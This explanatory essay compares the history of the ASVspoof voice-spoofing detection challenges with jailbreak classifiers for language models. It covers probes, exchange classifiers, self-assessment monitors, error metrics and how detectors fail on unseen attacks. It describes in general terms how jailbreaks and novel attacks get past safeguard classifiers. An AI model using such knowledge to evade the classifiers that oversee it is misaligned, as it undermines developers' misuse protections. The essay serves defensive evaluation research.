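# What the contest between voice spoofing and its detectors suggests about the future of jailbreak classifiers

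## What are voice spoofing detectors and jailbreak classifiers, and how are they scored?

Speaker verification software decides from a person's voice whether they are who they claim to be. Banks use it to authenticate customers over the telephone, and it also controls access to buildings and personal devices. A spoofing detector, usually called a countermeasure in the speech literature, works alongside it to distinguish live human speech from recordings and machine-made imitations. A jailbreak classifier does a comparable job for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It screens conversations for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, such as help making a chemical weapon.

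The two fields are worth comparing because both use a trained classifier to protect a valuable system from attackers who can change their methods after training ends. Speech researchers have tested spoofing detectors publicly since 2015 in a series of challenges called ASVspoof, whereas the record for jailbreak classifiers covers only a few years.

### Spoofed speech and its detection

A spoofing attack presents synthetic, converted or replayed speech as a real person's live voice. In a replay attack, the simplest kind, the attacker records the victim and plays the recording to the microphone. Text-to-speech software generates new sentences in the victim's voice from typed words. Voice conversion makes a recording of someone else sound like the victim while keeping the words. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (Sahidullah, Delgado and colleagues, 2019)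 also discusses human mimics, but a mimic produces entirely natural speech, with no trace of a loudspeaker or synthesis program for a detector to find.

Without a detector, speaker verification is easy to fool. In one early experiment that Sahidullah and colleagues review, replaying recordings of spoken digits raised the share of impostors accepted from 1% to 89% for male voices and from 5% to 100% for female voices. In another, synthetic speech raised that share from zero to over 70%. Those verification systems are long obsolete, but attacks have also become easier. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) report in *ASVspoof 5*, the full results paper for the most recent challenge, that with current software, cloning a voice requires only a few seconds of the victim's speech and no special expertise.

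The classical detector treats the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. It cuts the recording into short frames, computes acoustic features X for each, and asks how probable those features are under a statistical model of natural speech and under one of spoofed speech. The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

score(X) = log p(X | natural) − log p(X | spoofed)

The system accepts the recording if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Most current detectors replace the two explicit models with a neural network, often one first trained on large collections of ordinary speech. The network still outputs a single number, and someone has to choose the threshold.

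### Where a jailbreak classifier sits

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so a jailbreak classifier is a second layer of defence. In *SoK*, a survey of such safeguards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) therefore count a jailbreak as successful only if the classifier lets the exchange through and the model produces harmful content.

A prompt classifier examines the user's input before the model answers, so the model doesn't have to generate a reply to a blocked prompt. An output classifier examines the reply. Some replies look harmless unless they are read with the prompt, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) switched to an exchange classifier, which evaluates both together as the model generates the reply.

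The remaining place for a classifier is inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these as input. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their production design for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs a probe on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models.

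A model can also assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's replies to collect a brief safety verdict and a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. The 78% therefore measures agreement with that classifier, not the share of all misuse caught.

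### Two errors with confusing names

Each of these systems can make two kinds of mistakes. Researchers in the two fields name them in opposite ways, because speech researchers treat genuine speech as the thing to detect, while jailbreak researchers are trying to detect the attack.

| Event | Speech literature | Jailbreak literature |
|---|---|---|
| The system blocks a genuine speaker or a harmless prompt | miss, false rejection | false positive, over-refusal |
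| The system lets an attack through | false alarm, false acceptance | false negative, missed attack |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At an EER of 5%, the detector rejects 5% of genuine recordings and accepts 5% of spoofed ones. The EER is convenient because it requires no assumption about how common attacks are or how much damage they do. Its serious defect is that the evaluator must already know which test recordings are genuine to find the threshold.

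ASVspoof used the EER as its main measure for stand-alone detectors until its fifth edition, in 2024, when the organisers replaced it with a detection cost function:

DCF = β × miss rate + false-acceptance rate, with β ≈ 1.90

A "miss" in this formula is the rejection of a genuine speaker. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the organisers' first summary of that challenge, gives the assumptions behind β. Accepting a spoofed recording is penalised ten times as heavily as rejecting a genuine one, but only 5% of recordings are assumed to be spoofed. β is therefore (1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9. The miss rate counts nearly twice as much as the rate of accepted spoofs, despite the tenfold penalty, because genuine recordings are assumed to be far more common.

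A system that accepts everybody has a miss rate of 0 and a false-acceptance rate of 1, which gives it a cost of 1.0, so a detector with that cost is no more useful than having none. A detector with a 5% rate of each error has a cost of 0.145. For systems that combine detection with speaker verification, the organisers use related "tandem" costs and a combined cost called a-DCF, which also penalise accepting an ordinary human impostor.

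### Calibration and the threshold fixed in advance

The organisers compute the cost twice. The minimum DCF uses the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct labels. The actual DCF uses a threshold fixed beforehand at −log β, or about −0.64. This threshold is right if the scores are calibrated, meaning that each score is a true log-likelihood ratio. A caller then passes if the recording is at least about half as probable under the genuine hypothesis as under the spoofed one. C_llr summarises calibration and discrimination over all thresholds, and a value of 1 bit or more means the scores are no more informative than a coin toss.

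The two costs can differ greatly. In the part of ASVspoof 5 that allowed outside training data, the entry with the lowest minimum DCF produced scores between 0 and 1, apparently probabilities. All of these scores lie above the official threshold of −0.64, so the detector accepted every recording as genuine. Wang, Delgado and colleagues largely fixed this with a one-line conversion of the scores. They consider poor calibration the lesser fault because a simple transformation can correct it, whereas a detector that ranks spoofed speech above genuine speech needs redesigning.

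EER can make a detector look somewhat better than it is when the detector is used on data other than the data it was calibrated on. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested a widely used detector that was trained on ASVspoof 2019 data, where its EER was 0.21%. With its threshold unchanged, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in recordings of public figures collected online, while accepting only 0.3% of the spoofed recordings. Its EER on the same recordings was 11.2%, which suggests a weakened but usable detector.

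Zhou and Wang also proved that a strictly increasing transformation of the scores never changes the EER, because it keeps the recordings in the same order. The EER therefore can't be used to detect this kind of failure or to measure its repair. The repair is also unreliable without labelled data. One automatic recalibration cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4% on the online recordings, but accepted every recording in a second dataset. The method implicitly assumed an even mix of genuine and spoofed recordings, while 96% of the material in that dataset was spoofed. The proof applies to other detectors too, but the audit covers only one, so the sizes of these effects may differ for others.

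### Attack success rate and refusal rate

Jailbreak research rarely uses the EER. Its main measure is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that get past the defence and achieve their aim. For example, in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an unguarded Claude model had an attack success rate of 86% on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, and adding classifiers reduced it to 4.4%.

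Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity and both measure it accurately. That quantity depends on which harmful requests the testers used, what resources the attacker had, what counted as success, and how the testers combined repeated tries. The last choice alone can change the result greatly. For example, an attack that works one time in ten has a success rate of 10% if each attempt counts separately, but about 65% if the attacker gets ten independent tries and needs only one success.

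Deciding what counts as harmful is no easier. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 40 replies that a standard automatic grader had marked as harmful, and found that only 3 met a stricter criterion of actionable harm. Scores depend just as much on which attacks are tested. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported that when Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model in July 2026, its new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind recent US export controls "in over 99% of cases", but that figure covers only one technique, which Anthropic already knew about.

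For the most serious risks, developers care more about universal jailbreaks than about single successes. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore pay people to attack the system and count high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. An attack counts if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

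Jailbreak classifiers are also scored on their refusal rate, the share of ordinary user traffic they block. Some of the blocked requests may be truly harmful, but these are rare enough that developers treat the refusal rate as a close approximation of the false-positive rate. Developers tolerate only very low rates. Cunningham and colleagues describe a refusal rate of 0.38% in an earlier system as a limit on its practical use. They set the thresholds of their test systems to block 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's own traffic in December 2025.

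### Why an EER and an attack success rate are not comparable

If a telephone service receives a million genuine calls a day, a spoofing detector working at an EER of 5% would reject 50,000 of them. A jailbreak classifier working within the limits just described would block between 500 and 1,000 of a million harmless requests.

If the telephone company now insists on the same limits, it must lower the threshold, which lets through more genuine callers but also more spoofed recordings. The EER alone does not determine how many more. If the scores of genuine and spoofed speech follow two bell curves of equal width, an EER of 5% means the centres of the curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Cutting false rejections to 0.1% then raises the share of spoofed recordings accepted from 5% to about 42%. At 0.05%, the same detector accepts half of them.

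Real detectors can catch fewer attacks than bell-curve scores would predict. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, on four language models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. Average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, reached 0.962. Like the EER, AUROC measures only ranking. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the families. In several cases, detection was well below what bell curves with the same AUROC would imply. For one attack family on one model, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the detection rate from 11% to 100%.

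Their thresholds also worked poorly on new data, much as in speech. One detector, calibrated to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. The tests used research detectors and small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages do not describe the classifiers now used in commercial systems. For those classifiers too, an attack success rate means little without the refusal rate at which the testers obtained it.

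### The ASVspoof rule on unseen attacks

ASVspoof is useful for forecasting because it tests detectors on attacks that were missing from their training data. Contestants build their detectors on training and development sets, then receive an evaluation set in which some or all of the attacks are unseen, meaning they were made by methods absent from the training data. A detector's generalisation gap is the difference between its error on familiar attacks and its error on unseen ones. Researchers have been able to study this gap in five challenges, held in 2015, 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024.

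The training, development and evaluation sets in ASVspoof 5 shared no attacks or speakers. The training set contained eight attacks, all text-to-speech. The development set contained eight, three of which used voice conversion. The evaluation set contained sixteen: six text-to-speech systems, three voice conversion systems and seven "adversarial" attacks, which add processing designed to mislead the spoofing detector, the speaker verification system or both.

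Some "unseen" attacks are still less new than others. The list of attacks in *ASVspoof 5* shows that several in the evaluation set closely resemble development attacks, for example by using the same speech generator with a different final stage. Contestants in the "closed" condition could use only the official data, but those in the "open" condition could add outside recordings and large pre-trained speech models, which may have exposed their detectors to methods similar to those in the evaluation set.

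An adaptive attack is one that its maker designs or tunes against the particular detector it faces, and an unseen attack need not be adaptive. The people who supplied the later ASVspoof 5 attacks did tune them, but against stand-in detectors that the organisers had built. They had no access to the contestants' detectors and could not try again after a failure, as somebody attacking a public chatbot can. A fixed test set also cannot measure repair time, the time from the first working attack to a deployed fix. That has to be measured from the history of attacks and defences outside the challenges.

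## What happened in each spoofing challenge when new attacks appeared?

Each ASVspoof edition tested detectors on something absent from their training data, though not always a new attack. In 2015 and 2019, the main change was the software that generated the speech. In 2017 it was the rooms and loudspeakers, and in 2021 it was telephone lines and unfamiliar genuine speakers. The 2024 edition changed most of these at once. Detectors handled most of the changes but failed badly on a few. These failures were rarely the ones someone would have predicted from the technology.

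The attacks in the editions up to 2021 are out of date, since they all predate current voice-cloning software. The organisers also changed how they scored entries. They ranked them by equal error rate in 2015 and 2017, mostly by a tandem cost (t-DCF) in 2019 and 2021, and by the minimum detection cost (minDCF) in 2024, so a lower score from one edition to the next is not evidence of progress.

### 2015: one hard attack among ten

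*ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) describes a contest that used ten ways of producing fake speech. Five of them, S1 to S5, supplied the spoofed recordings for training and development. The evaluation set added S6 to S10, which were new to the contestants. It held 18,400 recordings of each of the ten attacks and 9,404 genuine recordings. None of the speech had background noise or telephone distortion. Twenty-eight teams asked for the data and sixteen submitted results.

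Most entries were close to perfect on familiar attacks. The lowest average EER was 0.003%, which amounts to less than one false rejection in 9,404 genuine recordings. On unseen attacks the lowest was 2.013%, from a different team. Wu and colleagues report that the second figure is 671 times the first, but this ratio means little because the first is so close to zero. The averages over all sixteen entries are more informative. They were 3.3% on familiar attacks and 9.3% on unseen ones.

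Good results on familiar attacks were also a poor guide to results on unseen ones. The overall winner ranked only tenth of sixteen on familiar attacks, with an EER of 0.408%, but it won because its EER rose to only 2.013% on unseen attacks. The team with the 0.003% score on familiar attacks reached 5.231% on unseen ones, so anyone choosing between the two detectors on the development data would have chosen the worse one.

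Most of the errors came from S10. MaryTTS, an open-source speech program, produced this attack by unit selection, which cuts recordings of the victim's voice into short pieces and joins them into new sentences. The other nine attacks passed through a vocoder, a program that builds a waveform from a description of its acoustic properties, and eight used the same vocoder. Four of the five "unseen" attacks shared their final stage with attacks in the training set. S10 used no vocoder, and some entries had error rates near 50% on it, no better than guessing.

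S10 was also the most damaging attack. The organisers' speaker verification system had an EER of 0.42% against ordinary impostors and 45.79% against S10. A second account of the challenge, also titled *ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015), tested another verification system, and S10 again did the most harm, raising the EER from 2.08% to 44.20%. A fraudster who can choose among the ten attacks will choose S10, so Wu and colleagues suggest that the error on the most effective attacks is a better measure of security than the average error.

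The repair came from changing what the detector measures. Todisco, Delgado and Evans observed in *A New Feature for Automatic Speaker Verification Anti-Spoofing* (2016) that a spoofing program has to imitate the features on which speaker verification relies, usually short-term spectra computed with a Fourier transform. A detector that uses the same features is therefore measuring what the spoofing program is likely to imitate best.

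They turned instead to the constant-Q transform, a tool from music analysis. The usual short-term Fourier transform has the same frequency resolution everywhere. With a window of 512 samples at 16,000 samples a second, its frequency bins are 31.25 Hz apart, so it misses a man's pitch drifting between 80 and 90 Hz. The constant-Q transform spaces its centre frequencies geometrically:

f_k = f_1 × 2^((k−1)/B)

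Here f_1 is the lowest frequency and B is the number of bins per octave. Q, the ratio of each centre frequency to its bandwidth, is then the same for every bin. This gives fine frequency resolution for low sounds and fine time resolution for high ones, roughly as in human hearing. The method then takes the logarithm of the power in each bin, resamples these values onto an evenly spaced frequency scale, and compresses them into a short list of numbers called constant-Q cepstral coefficients. A classical likelihood-ratio classifier took these coefficients as input.

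With these features, the average EER on the five unseen attacks fell to 0.46%, from a previous best of 1.67%. The slides for the same work, *A new feature for automatic speaker verification anti-spoofing* (2016), report an EER of 1.065% on S10, an 87% relative improvement, which implies an earlier EER of about 8%. An 8% EER on one attack accounts for almost all of a 1.67% average over five, so the earlier detector must have made almost no errors on the other four. *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient* (2020) describes the new features as the first solution capable of detecting S10, which slightly overstates the advance, because a detector with an 8% EER already catches most S10 spoofs.

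More importantly, Todisco and colleagues worked after the contest, when everyone knew which attack had caused the difficulty. Their result shows that researchers could repair the weakness once they had seen it, but it is much weaker evidence that the new features would detect the next unfamiliar attack.

### 2017: replay in new rooms

The second edition, described in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge* by Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues, dealt only with replay. Volunteers spoke short pass-phrases into Android phones, and collaborators then played and re-recorded these phrases with different combinations of room, loudspeaker and microphone. The training set covered three such combinations, the development set ten and the evaluation set 110. Contestants thus knew the kind of attack in advance but not most of the conditions in which they would meet it. The replayed recordings raised the EER of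 a conventional speaker verification system from 1.76% to 31.46%.

The organisers gave every team a baseline detector built on constant-Q cepstral coefficients, the features that had just succeeded against S10, the hardest synthetic attack. Its EER on replayed speech was 24.77%, or 30.60% when it was trained on the training set alone. Of the 49 teams that submitted results, only 20 improved on 24.77%. The best entry reached 6.73% and the runner-up 12.34%, while the average was about 26%. Success against S10 had carried over very little to replayed speech.

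The 2017 challenge reported no separate score for familiar recording conditions, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap for it. After the event, the organisers used the scores of the better entries to sort the replayed recordings into six groups, so the hardest group was hardest by construction. It contained 365 of the 12,008 replayed recordings, all made with high-quality equipment for both recording and playback. Cheap equipment distorts speech, which makes the attack easier to detect. Kinnunen and colleagues also note that if an attacker bypasses the microphone and injects an exact digital copy of a genuine recording, no analysis of the sound can tell the two apart.

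### 2019: seen, half-seen and unseen methods

The third edition covered both kinds of attack in separate tasks and drew 62 teams. For the main task, on synthetic and converted speech, the organisers assembled 17 attack systems. Some used neural networks to generate the waveform and could produce speech that listeners were unable to tell from a real voice. Six of the systems supplied the training and development data. The evaluation set contained speech from two of those six and from the other 11.

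The main score was now the tandem cost, which adds up the cost of errors made by a contestant's detector and by the organisers' speaker verification system running behind it. A value of 1 means that the detector contributes nothing. The verification system makes mistakes even behind a perfect detector, so the lowest possible cost in this task was 0.0627. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports a best cost of 0.0692, just above that minimum, with an EER of 0.22%. The winning entry combined seven neural networks, while the best entry that used a single model had a cost of 0.1562 and an EER of 5.06%.

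Nautsch and colleagues then divided the evaluation attacks by how new they were. An attack system has two main parts, an acoustic model that determines how the speech should sound and a waveform generator that produces it. They called an attack "known" if it was identical to one in the training data, "varied" if it shared one of the two parts, and "unknown" if both were new. The five leading entries did about as well on the unknown attacks as on the known ones, and sometimes better, although one would expect errors to increase with novelty. Their results on the varied attacks were widely scattered.

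A single attack, A17, a voice conversion system that modifies an existing waveform directly, explains most of the scatter. Nautsch and colleagues suggest that the wholly unknown systems may have left traces similar to those of the known ones, or that the varied attacks may be peculiar in some way. If the second explanation is right, knowing part of an attack's design helps little, and an attacker might get past a detector by slightly adjusting a familiar method. But when they excluded A17, the varied attacks looked much more like the others, which suggests that only that system was peculiar.

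A17 was a smaller problem than its high tandem costs suggest, because it would seldom have fooled the verification system. The winning entry had a tandem cost of 0.4418 on A17, more than six times its overall cost, but a perfect detector would have scored 0.4218. That floor is so high because the tandem cost is scaled by the damage an attack would do with no useful detector in place, and A17 would have done little. The floors for A17 and for all attacks together imply that the verification system accepted A17 recordings less than a tenth as often as it accepted spoofed recordings overall. The other four leading entries did fail to detect A17, with costs between 0.78 and 0.88. S10 in 2015 was a worse case, since it was both the hardest attack to detect and the most effective.

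Nautsch and colleagues compared the ten best entries in the 2015 and 2019 editions and concluded that spoofing detection had kept pace with speech synthesis, since error rates were similar although the later attacks were far more advanced. They warn that the two databases differ in design as well as in attacks, so the comparison is better evidence that detectors had not obviously lost ground than that they had kept pace exactly.

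For the replay task, the organisers this time simulated the rooms and the playback equipment on a computer, and the best entry had an EER of 0.39%. The ranking counted only these simulated recordings, so it rewarded detectors for learning the simulation. The organisers had also hidden a small set of real replayed recordings in the test data, and on these the same entry had an EER of 30.74%. Among the systems for which Nautsch and colleagues give figures, the best on real replay was one of the two simple baselines, at 12.73%. Only the real recordings contained background noise, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the simulated and real results.

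### 2021: familiar attacks, unfamiliar speech

In the fourth edition, the organisers released no new training data. The 54 teams had to train their detectors on the 2019 data and then run them on three new evaluation sets, which made this the strictest test so far of whether a detector still works when conditions change.

For the telephone task, the organisers reused the thirteen attack methods of the 2019 evaluation and sent new recordings through real internet and public telephone connections, so only the transmission was new. Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that the best entry had an EER of 1.32% and a minimum t-DCF of 0.2177. Detectors trained on clean speech therefore withstood telephone transmission quite well on average, but they did much worse on one voice conversion attack, A18. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, a fuller analysis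 of the same contest, show that the median cost for A18 among the ten best entries was about 0.4 on untransmitted audio and above 0.8 on audio sent through the public telephone network.

In the replay task, detectors trained on simulated rooms had to work in nine real ones. They did poorly, as the hidden test of 2019 had suggested they would. The best EER was 24.25%, and the best minimum t-DCF was 0.6824, against a floor of 0.12. High-quality recording and playback devices again made the attack harder to detect, as did recording the victim from close by.

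The third task, on deepfakes, had no speaker verification system to protect. Contestants had to pick out fake speech in compressed audio like that posted online, and were again scored by EER. During a six-week practice phase, teams could submit scores for part of the data up to three times a day and see the results. The lowest error fell from 11.6% to 0.10%. In the final evaluation, each team had one submission, on data that nobody had been able to probe, and the lowest error was 15.64%.

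Yamagishi and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to the practice data, and the final set certainly offered plenty that was new. It contained speech from more than 100 spoofing algorithms, some additional compression methods, and recordings from two earlier voice conversion contests that had played no part in ASVspoof before. Liu and colleagues were later able to separate these factors by recalculating the winner's EER with genuine and spoofed recordings from different sources:

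| Genuine speech from | Spoofed speech from | Winner's EER |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | All sources | 15.63% |
| 2019 challenge | All sources | 0.55% |
| 2019 challenge | The two voice conversion contests | 0.60% |
| 2018 voice conversion contest | All sources | 23.39% |
| 2020 voice conversion contest | All sources | 16.98% |

The detector separated genuine speech from all of the attacks, even the unfamiliar ones, with an error of about half a percent, as long as the genuine speech came from the source it had trained on. The error rose when the genuine speech came from somewhere else, because the detector gave these real speakers scores much like those of the fakes. The most dramatic failure in the ASVspoof record was therefore mainly a failure to recognise unfamiliar people as genuine, and a count of missed attacks at a fixed threshold might not have revealed it.

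Later detectors did far better on the same data. Liu and colleagues list one with an EER of 2.85% on the deepfake task and 0.82% on the telephone task. Its developers built it on a speech network pre-trained on outside recordings, which the 2021 rules forbade, so these figures are not contest results. The developers could also study the published evaluation set. Even so, the figures explain why the organisers opened a second category in the next edition.

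### ASVspoof 5: an old attack returns

The fifth edition took place in 2024 with fifty-three teams, and Wang and colleagues published the full analysis in 2026. The challenge used recordings from nearly two thousand people, each with their own microphone and room, whereas earlier editions used about a hundred speakers in studio-quality conditions. All sixteen evaluation attacks were unseen. Teams could use outside data and pre-trained speech models only in the open condition, and these could not overlap with the evaluation recordings or speakers.

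The hardest attack for the better half of the closed entries was A19. (Labels restart in this edition, so this attack is unrelated to the A19 of 2019.) It was a unit-selection voice from MaryTTS, the program that had produced S10 nine years earlier. The easiest attacks to detect were two recent systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. Among these attacks, the more sophisticated ones were therefore easier to detect.

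A19 was probably difficult for the same reason as S10 in 2015. Unit selection pastes together pieces of real recordings, so only the joins are artificial. None of the eight training attacks was made this way. A detector trained on them learns to recognize the traces that modern speech generators leave, and A19 contains few of those traces. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from the spread of results across attacks that closed-condition detectors had learned the traits of particular families of spoofing systems rather than cues common to all of them.

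In the open condition, A19 was among the easiest attacks to detect. Most of the leading open entries fine-tuned one of two pre-trained speech networks, wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, to recognise spoofing. A network trained on a lot of continuous natural speech may well detect an unnatural join between two natural fragments. But the rules also allowed teams to train on other collections of spoofed speech, and some older collections contain concatenated voices, so A19 may not have been new to some entries. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. The first would mean that pre-training helps against methods nobody has anticipated, while the second would only mean that old attacks are worth keeping in the training set.

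Teams did much better in the open condition than in the closed one in both tasks. The clearest comparison is in Wang and colleagues' figures for the second task, which combined spoofing detection with speaker verification. The same team won both conditions, with a minimum a-DCF (the combined cost) of 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.07 in the open one. For detection alone, four of the five best open entries had EERs between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample of 6,000 evaluation recordings. Costs also fell for the adversarial attacks, although these remained harder on the whole than ordinary synthetic or converted speech.

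Pre-training changed which attack was hardest to detect, but detectors still did badly on the hardest one. In the open condition this was A28, for which Wang and colleagues give a minDCF of 0.33. With the weights used in this challenge, a detector's minDCF can be at most 2.9 times its EER, so 0.33 implies an EER of at least 11% on that attack, about three times the error of the leading entries on the whole set. A28 was YourTTS, a voice-cloning model from 2022 that anybody could download ready-trained with the free Coqui toolkit. Wang and colleagues do not say why it was so difficult. It was not one of the adversarial attacks, and its age and design would not have distinguished it in advance from the cloning systems that detectors caught easily.

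The other severe test used compression rather than a new attack. The organisers passed some of the evaluation recordings, both genuine and spoofed, through Encodec, a codec that compresses and reconstructs audio with a neural network. Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, was the hardest compression condition. In the closed condition, the best entry had a minDCF of 0.35 on Encodec speech and the second best had 0.55. Open entries again did much better, with the top three below 0.2, but the median for the better half of them was 0.26, compared with below 0.2 for every other kind of compression.

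Encodec causes trouble because it rebuilds the waveform in much the same way as a speech synthesiser does. After compression, a real person's voice carries traces like those a detector has learned to treat as proof of forgery. Some participants asked the organisers what "spoofed" should mean in that case. The challenge counted only text-to-speech and voice conversion as spoofing, so compressed real speech was still genuine. As neural codecs and speech enhancement spread through ordinary calls, a detector that relies on these traces will reject more genuine callers, even if attackers do nothing. Changes in legitimate speech also caused problems for detectors in the 2021 deepfake task.

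The table below lists the results for each edition. They can be compared only within a row, because different rows use different data and often different measures. "None given" means the organisers published no separate figure for familiar attacks. The two ASVspoof 5 rows use the combined task because it has the clearest published figures.

| Edition | New element | Best result on familiar attacks | Best result on unseen attacks or conditions | Hardest attack |
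|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Five new synthesis and conversion methods | EER 0.003% | EER 2.013% | S10, unit selection |
| 2017 | Replay in new rooms with new devices | None given | EER 6.73% | Replay with high-quality equipment |
| 2019, synthetic speech | Eleven new methods, some with neural waveform generators | None given | EER 0.22%, min t-DCF 0.0692 (two of thirteen attacks familiar) | A17, voice conversion |
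| 2019, replay | Real recordings hidden among simulated ones | EER 0.39% (simulated) | EER 12.73% (real, by a baseline) | Real replay with background noise |
| 2021, telephone | Real telephone transmission | None given | EER 1.32%, min t-DCF 0.2177 | A18, voice conversion |
| 2021, replay | Real rooms after simulated training | None given | EER 24.25%, min t-DCF 0.6824 | Replay with high-quality equipment at close range |
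| 2021, deepfake | Over 100 methods and new sources of genuine speech | EER 0.10% (practice data) | EER 15.64% | Speech from neural vocoders |
| ASVspoof 5, closed | Sixteen new attacks, nearly 2,000 speakers, neural codec | None given | min a-DCF 0.28 | A19, unit selection |
| ASVspoof 5, open | The same, with outside data and pre-trained models allowed | None given | min a-DCF 0.07 | A28, YourTTS voice cloning |

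## Do the winning detectors work outside the challenge?

Detectors that do well in a spoofing challenge usually do much worse on recordings from elsewhere, unless their developers retrain them. Most of the evidence comes from cross-dataset tests, in which researchers run a finished detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on. These tests change the software behind the fakes, the speakers, the rooms, the microphones and the compression all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused the errors.

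### The ASVspoof 5 entries on other data

After the 2024 challenge, Wang and colleagues invited the five leading teams in the open condition to run their detectors on other data, and four accepted. Each detector scored 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings from each of several older ASVspoof sets. It also scored 6,000 recordings from In-the-Wild, a collection of real and faked speech of 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video sites.

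In a second experiment, the same researchers trained a simpler detector seven times, on the 2015, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 training sets alone and in combination. They built it on wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech network that leading entries had also used. The table gives the range of EERs in both experiments.

| Test data | Four leading ASVspoof 5 entries | Simpler detector, seven training choices |
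|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% | 9.1% to 19.6% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% | not tested |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech | 16.3% to 26.6% | 3.9% to 11.7% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 13.1% to 25.6% | 7.3% to 17.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.6% to 14.9% | 1.8% to 9.1% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.9% to 14.7% | 2.0% to 12.3% |

The four entries had EERs above 10% in 19 of their 20 results outside ASVspoof 5. They had trouble even with the attacks from 2015, which are crude by today's standards. Three of the entries had their worst result on the 2019 data and the fourth had its second worst there, although the winner of that year's contest had an EER of 0.22%. Using a large pre-trained network therefore did not make up for a lack of training on similar material. The entry with the best result on In-the-Wild was also the worst of the four on the 2019 and 2021 telephone data,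 so a good score on one outside test did not predict a good score on another.

Some of these errors may be genuine speakers whom the detectors mistook for fakes. The genuine recordings in ASVspoof 5 were made in much more varied conditions than those in the older challenges. The EER can't separate these mistakes from fakes that the detectors accepted as genuine. A bank with one fixed threshold would also usually do worse than these figures suggest.

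On ASVspoof 5, the simpler detector was far less accurate than the four entries, but it was more accurate on almost all the other data. On the 2019 data and the 2021 deepfake data, even the worst of its seven versions had a lower EER than the best of the four entries. The two experiments used different samples, but sampling is unlikely to explain gaps this large. More likely, the teams had tuned their entries so closely to ASVspoof 5 that the entries lost accuracy on other data.

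Mixing the training sets lowered the average EER across 14 test collections only slightly, from 11.7% with the best single set to 11.0% with the best mixture. With that mixture, the EER was 1.6% on a set of fakes from vocoders but 25.9% on Codecfake, a set made with neural audio codecs. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the seven choices of training data gave acceptable error rates on every collection.

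### Real-world recordings, 2022 to 2025

Nicolas Müller and colleagues published In-the-Wild in 2022, and it became the standard test of whether a detector works on fakes that people post online. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (Singh, Nair and colleagues, 2026), detectors with 99% accuracy on ASVspoof data had EERs above 50% in the 2022 study, which is worse than guessing.

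Later tests gave similar results for detectors of that generation. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, ran 12 open detectors on 14 test sets. Eleven of the 12 had trained on ASVspoof 2019. Three detectors without a pre-trained speech network had EERs of 0.8% to 4.6% on the 2019 evaluation data, but 43% to 53% on In-the-Wild. The best detector with such a network reached 6.7% on In-the-Wild after training on the same 2019 data, so pre-training clearly helped, but it did not make detectors reliable. The most accurate detector on the 2019 data, with an EER of 0.12%, had an EER of 22% on ASVspoof 5 and 39% on Codecfake. No open detector had an average EER below 13.8% across the 14 sets.

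Three companies also submitted detectors, with average EERs of 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.7%. The companies may have trained them on material close to some of the test sets, so these results are weaker evidence of how the detectors would perform on unfamiliar data. Even so, their EERs on ASVspoof 5 ranged from 9.9% to 16.3%.

Small differences between such figures mean little. Dowerah and colleagues report an EER of 5.1% for one detector on Fake-or-Real, a public test set, while *DetectZoo* (2026), which describes another evaluation toolkit, reports 12.8% for the same detector and test set.

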